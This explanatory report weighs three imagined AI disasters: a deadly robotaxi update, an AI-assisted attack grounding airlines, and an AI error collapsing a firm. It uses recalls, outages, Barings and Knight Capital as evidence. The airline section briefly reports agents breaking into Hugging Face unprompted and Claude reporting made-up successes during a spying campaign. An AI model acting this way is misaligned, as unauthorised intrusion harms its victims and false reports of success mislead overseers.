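Scattered losses can change a technology's future if somebody counts them. The US Navy gave up on large airships after crashes that no newsreel had filmed, because it owned the ships and knew what it had lost. Evidence of harm from chatbots is divided among families, courts and companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. If companies had to report every death or serious injury linked to their chatbots, regulators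 could look for a pattern without waiting for one case to become famous.

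## Could a software update make self-driving cars deadly?

The first disaster Wooldridge imagines is a deadly software update to self-driving cars. The evidence on this risk is much better than the evidence on chatbots, because companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report their crashes to the federal government. Part of the scenario has already happened. Waymo is a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and in the autumn of 2025 an update made about 3,000 of its cars liable to drive past stopped school buses, though they didn't hit anyone.

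### How an update reaches a fleet

A driverless car's software interprets sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and chooses a path. The company can replace this software *over the air*, meaning through a wireless connection. In a typical design, the car downloads the new version while the old one is still running, checks a digital signature to confirm that the file came from the company, and stores it in a separate part of its memory. The car switches to the new version the next time it parks, but keeps the old one in case the new one fails to start.

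Engineers first run the new software in simulation. They replay recorded drives to find where it behaves differently from the old version, and they build artificial scenes that would be too dangerous to stage, such as a child running out from behind a van. A simulator can cover far more miles in a night than a fleet of real cars, but only in scenes that somebody has recorded or invented. In a replay, other drivers also can't react to the new software. If it brakes earlier than the old version did, the car behind still moves as it did in the recording.

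Companies then usually release the update in stages, starting with a few cars, often with a safety driver aboard. If a fault appears, they can halt the release, restore the older software or send out a quick correction. They can also keep the cars away from situations that trigger the fault.

American regulators call a fix for a safety defect a recall even when no car has to go back to a garage. In February 2023 Tesla recalled more than 360,000 cars because its "Full Self-Driving" software might cause crashes. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the word "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for an over-the-air update.

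### The school-bus update

Waymo explained its school-bus fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to stop cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no known trouble with school buses until a version dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour. After that change, the software could wrongly treat a waiting Waymo as blocking the bus and move the car forward while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

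The fault came from combining an old feature with a new one, so testing the new feature alone might not have revealed it. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues more generally that software is very prone to error, and increasingly so as systems grow more complex.

Waymo put the new version on most of its fleet in mid-September. The first known incident was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a hotfix in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then its cars had received 12 traffic citations for the fault. In Austin, Texas, one car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

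The hotfix didn't solve the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating others from January 2026. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars, because most of the incidents had happened after the company said its remedy was complete. Waymo could change the software in its whole fleet within two weeks, but this speed helped only if the correction worked.

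### One fault in 2,000 cars

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. If each of two drivers has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious error in a given minute, the chance that both make one is one in a trillion. But two cars running the same software are likely to make the same error when they face the same scene. Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* for many machines failing at once because they share a faulty part or faulty software.

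Suppose a company runs 2,000 robotaxis that each drive 150 miles a day, or 300,000 miles a day in total. The distance per car is realistic, since Waymo has reported more than 4 million miles a week, or roughly 150 to 190 miles a day for each car. Before updating the whole fleet, the company tries the new software on 20 cars for two weeks.

| How often the fault strikes | In the 20 trial cars | In all 2,000 cars |
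|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 miles | About 42 times in two weeks | 300 times a day |
| Once in a million miles | 4% chance of striking at all | About twice a week |
| Whenever a rare trigger occurs | Never, unless the trigger occurs | In every affected car at once |

The trial would probably reveal the common fault on the first day, but it would almost certainly miss the one-in-a-million fault, which would then cause an incident every few days. Waymo began its hotfix about six weeks after the first known school-bus incident. At that pace, the hypothetical fleet would have about 13 incidents before the correction began. A fleet of 20,000 cars, the number Waymo reportedly plans to reach, would have more than 130.

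Only the last row of the table resembles a Hindenburg moment. A wrong map, a lost network connection, a storm or even a date can affect every car at the same time. A two-week trial won't reveal the problem if the trigger doesn't occur during it.

### Fleets that failed together

Several fleets have already failed in this way, mostly by stopping. On the night of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reported that some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes. Some couldn't open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

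In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo had to take its cars off the road, as eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* recounts. Waymo later explained that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and that the blackout had caused a surge of these requests. The cars relied on the same remote staff as well as the same software, and the requests overloaded the staff.

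On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo robotaxis got stuck in traffic after fireworks and some ran out of power, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm in November because cars couldn't get through flooded streets.

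A self-driving car that can't handle a situation can usually stop, unlike an aircraft in flight. Stopping isn't always safe, since a stationary car may block an ambulance or be in the path of fast traffic, but it is much less likely to kill people than driving on.

The failures on freeways were more worrying because the cars kept moving. On 18 May 2026 seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that failed to recognise the roadworks or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

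That correction was incomplete too. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymos entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times between 1 October and 9 November, without a collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called this "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars, but was still working on a lasting remedy.

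The second recall that day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In one case, a Waymo followed an officer's directions, something blocked its view of the officer, and then there was a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Waymo's quickest protection has often been to limit where its cars go. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. While engineers worked on a permanent remedy, the company tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and sent the cars new maps. Such restrictions can take effect before anyone understands the fault, but someone has to notice it first.

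### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles with no human driver. The company calculates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities would have had 55 more crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo's total was 95% lower, which implies about three such crashes for Waymo and 58 for the human drivers. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated.

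The company compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, and counts crashes regardless of fault (Waymo, 2026). This is fairer than a comparison with all American driving, which includes icy mountain roads and drunk drivers on rural highways. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page used human crash rates for surface streets, so at least those figures were a poor guide to freeways, where the cars had some of their worst trouble in 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

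The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found a smaller but still large advantage. It studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo did worse than human drivers in only one of the four cities, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

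A good average safety record doesn't rule out a rare disaster. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, or two or three over the roughly 200 million miles Waymo now drives each year. Even a perfect fleet of that size would save only two or three lives a year. An update that killed 30 people would cancel at least ten years of this benefit, and crash statistics from before the update might not reveal the risk. A larger fleet would save more lives each year, but a bad update could also reach more cars.

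### Tesla's much larger fleet

Tesla can send an update to far more cars than Waymo can, but most of those cars still need a person to watch the road. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving. It had 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights, and these included 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025).

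If those cars averaged only five miles a day with the system on, a fault that occurs once every million miles would happen about 14 times a day. Even if drivers corrected nine out of ten of these mistakes, about ten a week would go uncorrected.

Reports of deaths have continued. In June 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that an automated driving system was in use (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in New Jersey that killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths, based on federal filings.

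Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so listing the system as "engaged" doesn't prove that the software caused the crash or was even steering at the time. The crashes happened one at a time and in different places, so they look more like the result of recurring weaknesses than of a sudden failure of the whole fleet.

Tesla is now removing the human driver as well. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the regulator opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal safety standards. In October NHTSA began reviewing a petition, supported by three video clips, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed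 limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries from the alleged speeding.

### What would have to fail at once

An update could kill many people within minutes only if it contained a fault that went undetected in both the simulations and the staged release. The fault would have to keep the cars moving when they should stop, and also disable the systems that avoid collisions or give them wrong information. A single trigger would also have to affect many cars before the company could take them off the road.

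Simulation and staged release did not stop the school-bus update. But according to Waymo's filing, the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working while the cars passed the buses. On 18 May, seven cars made the same dangerous mistake, though in a place with few people on foot. Most of the protections failed in one case or the other, but neither case came close to a mass killing.

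An ordinary mistake therefore seems unlikely to cause deadly failures in many cars at once in any one year. A series of similar crashes over several weeks, before engineers find the cause, is much more likely and could kill as many people. An attacker who could send updates with the company's signature would be more dangerous than a careless engineer, because the attacker could choose the trigger and switch off the protections.

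### What happened after Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, so it never correctly predicted her path. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

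Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and the company stopped testing on public roads everywhere for about nine months. In December 2020, Uber handed its self-driving business to a start-up, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora. The rest of the industry suffered some damage. Toyota and Nvidia temporarily paused their own road tests, and the motoring organisation AAA found that the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car had risen from 63% to 73%. But in December 2018, Waymo opened a paid robotaxi service in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe.

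On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had not been open with them about the dragging.

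Sherwood News reported that Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software and began laying off contract workers. Its chief executive resigned that November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. The accident badly damaged Cruise, but the company's lack of openness and its losses also contributed to the closure.

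Waymo kept growing after December 2023, when Naked Capitalism (2023), summarising an article by the transport writer Christian Wolmar, described most of the industry as "increasingly in reverse gear". That was true of Cruise, but California allowed Waymo to expand its paid service to Los Angeles in March 2024, less than five months after suspending Cruise. In September 2026 Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state, its busiest month there, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The flooding and construction-zone recalls earlier that year had not kept passengers away, but the September figure predates the freeway ban.

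Both accidents hurt the company involved far more than its rivals. But each had a single victim, and regulators could treat the fault as one company's problem. They might not if an update killed dozens of people in an evening, since every driverless fleet relies on updates. California has so far remained selective, barring only Waymo in November 2026, and only from freeways. But with Uber and Cruise gone, Waymo probably provides most driverless rides in the United States, so banning it completely would shut down much of the industry.

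## Could an AI-assisted attack ground the world's airlines?

Computer failures have stopped large numbers of flights several times since 2022, apparently without help from AI. The most widespread cancelled about one flight in 20 worldwide on its first day. Wooldridge's second imagined disaster, an AI-powered hack that grounds airlines around the world, would have to be many times larger. A regional grounding that lasts a few days is plausible. A worldwide one is much less likely, though AI has made it less far-fetched.

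### The systems airlines share

An aircraft that is fuelled, crewed and fit to fly can still have to stay at the gate because a computer elsewhere has failed.

| System | What it does | Who suffers when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Check-in and boarding | Matches passengers and bags to flights | Every airline that shares it at that airport |
| Crew scheduling | Finds pilots and cabin crew who are in the right city and within their legal working hours | Usually one airline |
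| Flight planning | Works out the route, the fuel and the balance of the load | One airline, or all the customers of one supplier |
| Air traffic control | Keeps aircraft apart | Every airline in that airspace |

Airlines share air traffic control because they use the same airspace, but they share other systems mainly to save money. An airline with two flights a day from Brussels has little need for its own check-in desks there. Software called MUSE lets several airlines use the same desks and kiosks, according to Computer Weekly. Sharing exposes airlines to common-cause failures like those in robotaxi fleets, except that one failure can stop several competing companies. Cho and Humphreys (2024), analysts at the US Congressional Research Service, point out in *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* that disruption may spread further when only a few providers supply a component.

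One cancelled flight also tends to cause others, because it leaves the aircraft and crew in the wrong city for their next departure. In December 2022 a winter storm put so many Southwest Airlines crews out of place that the company's scheduling system couldn't keep up, and Southwest cancelled more than 60% of its flights on two separate days. The following month, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted domestic departures for about an hour and a half after someone accidentally deleted a file in the system that sends safety notices to pilots.

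### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells software that protects computers from hackers. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a small file to help the software recognise new kinds of attack. The software could handle 20 fields of data, but the file contained 21. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), this mismatch made the software read the wrong part of memory, which crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

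Many of those computers belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Airlines cancelled 5,078 flights that day, or 4.6% of the world's schedule, and BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported more than 46,000 delays. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed could not restart properly, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. It took ten days to get about 99% of the crashed computers back online.

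Most airlines recovered quickly, but Delta cancelled 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-tracking software could not keep up with the changes. Delta Air Lines (2024) estimated that it lost about $380 million in revenue and had $170 million in extra expenses, but saved $50 million on fuel.

Wooldridge's complaint about poor testing fits this case well. CrowdStrike released the file without trying it on a small group of customers first, and customers had no way to delay it. The company has since added staged releases and given customers more control. But nothing in its account suggests that it was racing a competitor. Security companies send out this kind of update quickly to keep up with attackers.

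### Ransomware at the check-in desk

On 19 September 2025 an attack disabled several European airports' MUSE software, which is supplied by Collins Aerospace, a subsidiary of the American company RTX. RTX's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, confirmed that the incident involved ransomware, which typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. There is no sign that AI played a part.

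The airports stayed open because staff could check passengers in by hand, but the work was slow. Security Affairs' *A cyberattack on Collins Aerospace disrupted operations at major European airports* gives an early count of 29 cancelled flights at Heathrow, Berlin and Brussels, which together had 1,105 departures scheduled that Saturday. The next day Brussels cancelled half its flights, according to DW. British Airways had a backup system and kept operating.

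Collins was still restoring the software the following Wednesday, when British police said they had arrested a man (Insurance Journal, *Collins Aerospace Working on Restoring Software for Airlines Hit by Cyberattack*, 2025). Brussels began installing a replacement system the next day, nearly a week after the attack.

Airlines worldwide use MUSE, according to Bloomberg's *Ransomware Hack Caused European Airport Delays, Canceled Flights* (2025), but the attack affected only a few airports. RTX said MUSE runs on its customers' own networks, which may have limited how far the attack spread.

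### The FAA's lost afternoon

The largest American stoppage was an accident. The FAA halted departures across the United States at about 3:30 p.m. on 13 November 2026, and flights did not resume until 8:15. The Associated Press called it the longest nationwide grounding in 25 years.

In Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), the agency says that about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds flooded its telecommunications network and destabilised old equipment. The flood disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. Investigators traced the excess traffic to a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where a contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new router. The network recovered once L3Harris blocked both sites.

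The FAA said it had "no indication that this was a cyberattack or an outside nefarious actor", although it was still looking for the root cause. Boggs (2026) reports in *What caused the FAA ground stop?* that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance. Sources told CBS News that a network update had set off the crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026).

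Operators cancelled about 12,462 American flights that day, more than twice the worldwide total on the first day of the CrowdStrike outage. The ground stop did not directly cause all of these cancellations. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began, and all of them landed safely. Some radios and radar feeds kept working, so controllers could talk to pilots and track their aircraft.

### What AI gives an attacker

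In November 2025, Anthropic published the first detailed account of a large cyberattack run mostly by AI. It said that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its AI model, Claude, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made a handful of important decisions.

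Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for them to check. The company also said that Claude's output sometimes included made-up successes, such as login details that didn't work. The campaign is a better precedent for the scale of an AI-assisted attack than for the damage it could do, because spies generally want a victim's computers to keep running.

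A year later, on 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Their tools could do nothing that a typical attacker couldn't, but they worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run on a large scale. The NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, and so fairly easy to detect, though future tools might be quieter.

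The FBI followed on 5 December with a public warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October against "multiple critical infrastructure sectors" around the world. The opening statement doesn't mention airlines, but it urges particular care from organisations that run self-service portals, cloud systems and links to suppliers, as most airlines do. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the bureau named no culprits and announced no arrests.

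These warnings concern tools that attackers were already using, and the strongest AI models are more capable. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. If open models still trail the leading ones by four to eight months, and that gap applies to hacking, criminals could have similar ability between April and August 2027.

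AI tools that are cheap and can run nonstop help most with an attack that needs many break-ins. Suppose an attacker could ground the world's airlines only by disabling five separate suppliers at the same time. With a 20% chance of success against each one, the chance of disabling all five is 0.03%. If AI raises each chance to 50%, the combined chance rises to about 3%, nearly 100 times higher. These numbers are invented, and the suppliers would not be fully independent, since some probably rely on the same software. But the attacker would also have to keep the first break-in secret until the last one succeeded, which is difficult with tools that are easy to detect.

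### Faster repairs and their risks

Defenders can use AI to find flaws too. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in early November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in its core in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a correspondingly higher rate. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the "marked rise" the agency reported three weeks later, because the attackers it described were using old weaknesses.

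In the long run, this work could favour defenders. Once a company fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them. But aviation has a lot of old equipment that is hard to fix or replace, including the FAA's network.

For now, the NCSC expects attackers to benefit more from AI. Its *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker loses almost nothing if an agent fails a thousand times, whereas an airline's agent could ground flights by wrongly shutting down the check-in system once.

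Security updates can also cause outages. Suppose an airline can install an update immediately, with a 2% chance of crashing an important system, or test it for five days first and cut that chance to 0.2%. Suppose also that a system crash and a break-in would do equal harm. If attackers have a 0.1% chance each day of exploiting the flaw that the update fixes, waiting five days adds about 0.5 percentage points of risk. Testing removes 1.8 points, so the airline should test first. If AI raises the attackers' daily chance to 1%, waiting adds about 5 points, and the airline should install the update untested. But if it does this with 50 updates, it can expect about one system crash.

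The NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) told organisations to prepare for many software updates, and KBY Technologies reports that the agency now wants them to install fixes within hours. The Associated Press reported that the US National Security Agency had an outage in November 2026, which the director of national intelligence attributed to the rush to fix flaws found by AI. A rushed fix could cause a similar outage at an airline, so AI might ground flights even without an attack.

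GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) lists testing and contingency planning among the difficulties that the CrowdStrike outage exposed. Contingency planning may matter more as updates speed up, because a company with less time to test updates needs a better plan in case one fails.

### A region or the whole world?

| Incident | What failed | Reach | Length of the main disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Crew scheduling, after a storm | One airline | About ten days |
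| January 2023 | Notices to pilots | United States | 90 minutes without departures |
| July 2024 | Windows computers running CrowdStrike | Many countries | About a day for most airlines, five for Delta |
| September 2025 | Shared check-in software | Several European airports | About a week at the worst-hit |
| November 2026 | Air traffic control network | United States | Under five hours without departures |

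In these five cases, the failures that stopped flights across a whole country were over within hours, while the longest ones affected a single airline or a few airports. Five cases are too few to establish a rule. But air traffic control is important enough that a government and its contractors respond to a failure immediately, and the fault is often in one place that engineers can isolate. Failures in crew scheduling and check-in take longer to fix because staff must sort out thousands of passengers, bags and crew members.

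A global grounding would be difficult because countries generally run their own air traffic control and airlines buy software from different suppliers. The CrowdStrike outage did not noticeably affect airlines within China, where few organisations used the company's products, and Russia reported no disruption. An attacker would probably need to disable something that nearly every airline depends on, such as a widely used operating system or cloud service. Even then, some airlines would keep flying by using backup systems or paper, as British Airways and the staff in Brussels did in 2025.

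An attack seems more likely to ground most of the world's aircraft through regulators' caution than through simultaneous break-ins everywhere. If hackers corrupted flight-planning data in one region, regulators elsewhere might stop flights until they had checked their own systems. In November 2026 the FAA halted departures nationwide even though part of its network was still working. Regulators around the world have also acted together before, when they grounded Boeing's 737 MAX within days of its second crash in March 2019. A worldwide grounding would probably end country by country as each regulator finished its checks.

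A successful attack on one region might stop most flights for a day or two and disrupt schedules for another week or two. The disruption could last longer than in the accidents in the table, because an attacker can destroy backups or attack again after the first repair. If engineers could not tell which data to trust, they might have to rebuild a system, which could take weeks. Manual procedures would let some flights leave in the meantime, but far fewer than usual.

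### Who would get the blame?

A grounding would be a poor parallel to the Hindenburg disaster because it would be more likely to strand passengers than kill them. When systems on the ground fail, the safe response is to stop departures and land the aircraft already flying. People could still die indirectly, especially if the same attack reached hospitals, as the CrowdStrike outage did. An attack that misled pilots or controllers while aircraft were in the air would be far more dangerous, but the attacker would need to defeat different systems and the people who monitor them.

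ASIS International's *Delta Air Lines Launches Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike Over July Outage* (2024) reports that Delta sued CrowdStrike for more than $500 million in losses after the outage, accusing it of forcing "untested and faulty updates" on customers. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's slow recovery on the airline's outdated computers. Rogelberg (2024) reports in *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say* that Delta's rivals benefited, which suggests that at least some unhappy customers switched airlines rather than giving up flying.

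AI hardly came into the argument, even though CrowdStrike describes the product that crashed as using "AI and machine learning". By 2026, AI was a more obvious possible cause. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that officials were already saying on the evening of the November ground stop that the agency's new AI system had not caused it. The system gathers data and doesn't feed air traffic control. The administration blamed old, overloaded technology, according to ABC News' *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 4 hours* (2026).

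If criminals used a downloaded model to ground flights, most people would probably blame the criminals first and then the airline or supplier that let them in. The company could hardly claim bad luck, because the NCSC found that basic precautions prevent nearly all such attacks. The attack would also have only a weak link to Wooldridge's complaint about hasty releases, because the NCSC attributed much of the rise in attacks to cheap open models and illegally resold access, which longer testing at a leading AI company would not prevent.

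AI itself would get much more of the blame if a well-known company's agents had attacked without anyone telling them to, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The government's wording could also matter, because an order from President Trump has American agencies writing "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stranded passengers might hear from the FBI that a super intelligence had helped ground their flight.

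## Could an AI mistake bring down a major company?

Wooldridge's third imagined disaster is the collapse of a major company after a bad decision by an AI system. Press reports of the warning compared this to the February 1995 collapse of Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. But one dishonest trader caused that collapse, and computers had little to do with it. A closer precedent is the American trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes of faulty automated trading in 2012.

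### How Barings failed

Nick Leeson ran Barings Futures Singapore, which traded contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Barings allowed him to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying on one and selling on the other. This carries little risk because a loss on one exchange is roughly offset by a gain on the other. Leeson also made huge, unauthorised one-sided bets on Japanese shares and bonds. He hid the losses in a secret account numbered 88888, according to The Independent.

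A minister told Parliament that the losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994 (Hansard, 1995). The bank's recorded capital, which absorbs losses, was about £350 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) says Barings might have survived if somebody had found the losses then. Instead, its draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million. Japanese shares began falling in mid-January, and by 27 February the loss had reached £827 million. Closing the remaining trades brought it to £927 million, more than two and a half times the bank's capital. About a quarter of the loss came on a single day.

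Leeson could hide all this because he controlled both the trading desk and the back office, which recorded and settled the trades. Banks normally separate these jobs so that nobody can make a trade and then falsify the record. Barings' own auditors had pointed out many of the weaknesses in August 1994, but managers acted too slowly or not at all.

Managers also missed warning signs that didn't depend on the accuracy of Leeson's records. At one point, his supposedly safe trading produced more than 60% of the revenue from the bank's worldwide derivatives business, and just before the collapse the group had sent Singapore funds worth twice the group's capital. According to Hansard, nobody asked why the bank appeared to be lending clients more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million.

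The Board of Banking Supervision's official *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) blamed Leeson's unauthorised trading and a failure of controls "of the most basic kind" (quoted in The Independent).

Barings is more useful as a lesson about controls than as a model for an AI blunder. Leeson knew about the losses and lied, whereas a trading program that simply makes bad decisions would leave an accurate record of them. A company that lets an AI agent both make payments and keep the only record of them repeats Barings' mistake. A second agent could check the first agent's records against the bank's statements, but if both use the same model, they may make the same error.

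### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code to take part.

The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later traced the failure step by step in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

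1. Knight meant the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Programmers reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.
2. Power Peg originally had a counter that told it to stop when it had filled an order. Knight moved this counter in 2005 and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one of them. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.
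4. On 1 August, from about 8:01 in the morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them.
5. After trading opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer tell when to stop.
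6. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. This turned on Power Peg there too.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. The eventual loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO, the July after the error.

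Knight had installed the code in stages, usually a sensible precaution, but the orders that triggered the fault presumably began only when the exchange's programme started, so the earlier stages could not reveal it. A two-week trial of a robotaxi update can likewise miss a fault if its rare trigger does not occur during the trial.

The Knight case partly supports Wooldridge's complaint about haste. The SEC approved the exchange's programme on 3 July, only four weeks before it started, and Knight had to be ready on the first day if it wanted the business. But the SEC did not blame the deadline, and a second technician could probably have found the missing code in a few minutes.

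### What an AI system would need

An AI system could repeat Knight's failure only if it could act without anyone's approval, acted faster than people could follow, controlled sums that were large compared with the company's capital, and had no effective limit on its actions. A chatbot that only advises a manager lacks the authority to act, however wrong its advice.

Knight did have some limits, but they did not stop the router. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing happened automatically when the total passed it. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits and updated slowly when trading was heavy.

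The firm built up $6.65 billion in positions in 45 minutes, or about $148 million a minute, and eventually lost about 7 cents on each dollar. The table shows how much an automatic stop might have saved, assuming the positions grew steadily and the loss per dollar stayed the same.

| Total position that stops trading | Time until the stop | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
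| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| No automatic stop | 45 minutes | $460 million |

A firm of Knight's size could not run its whole business within a $2 million limit. But even the very loose limit of $1 billion would have saved Knight about $390 million.

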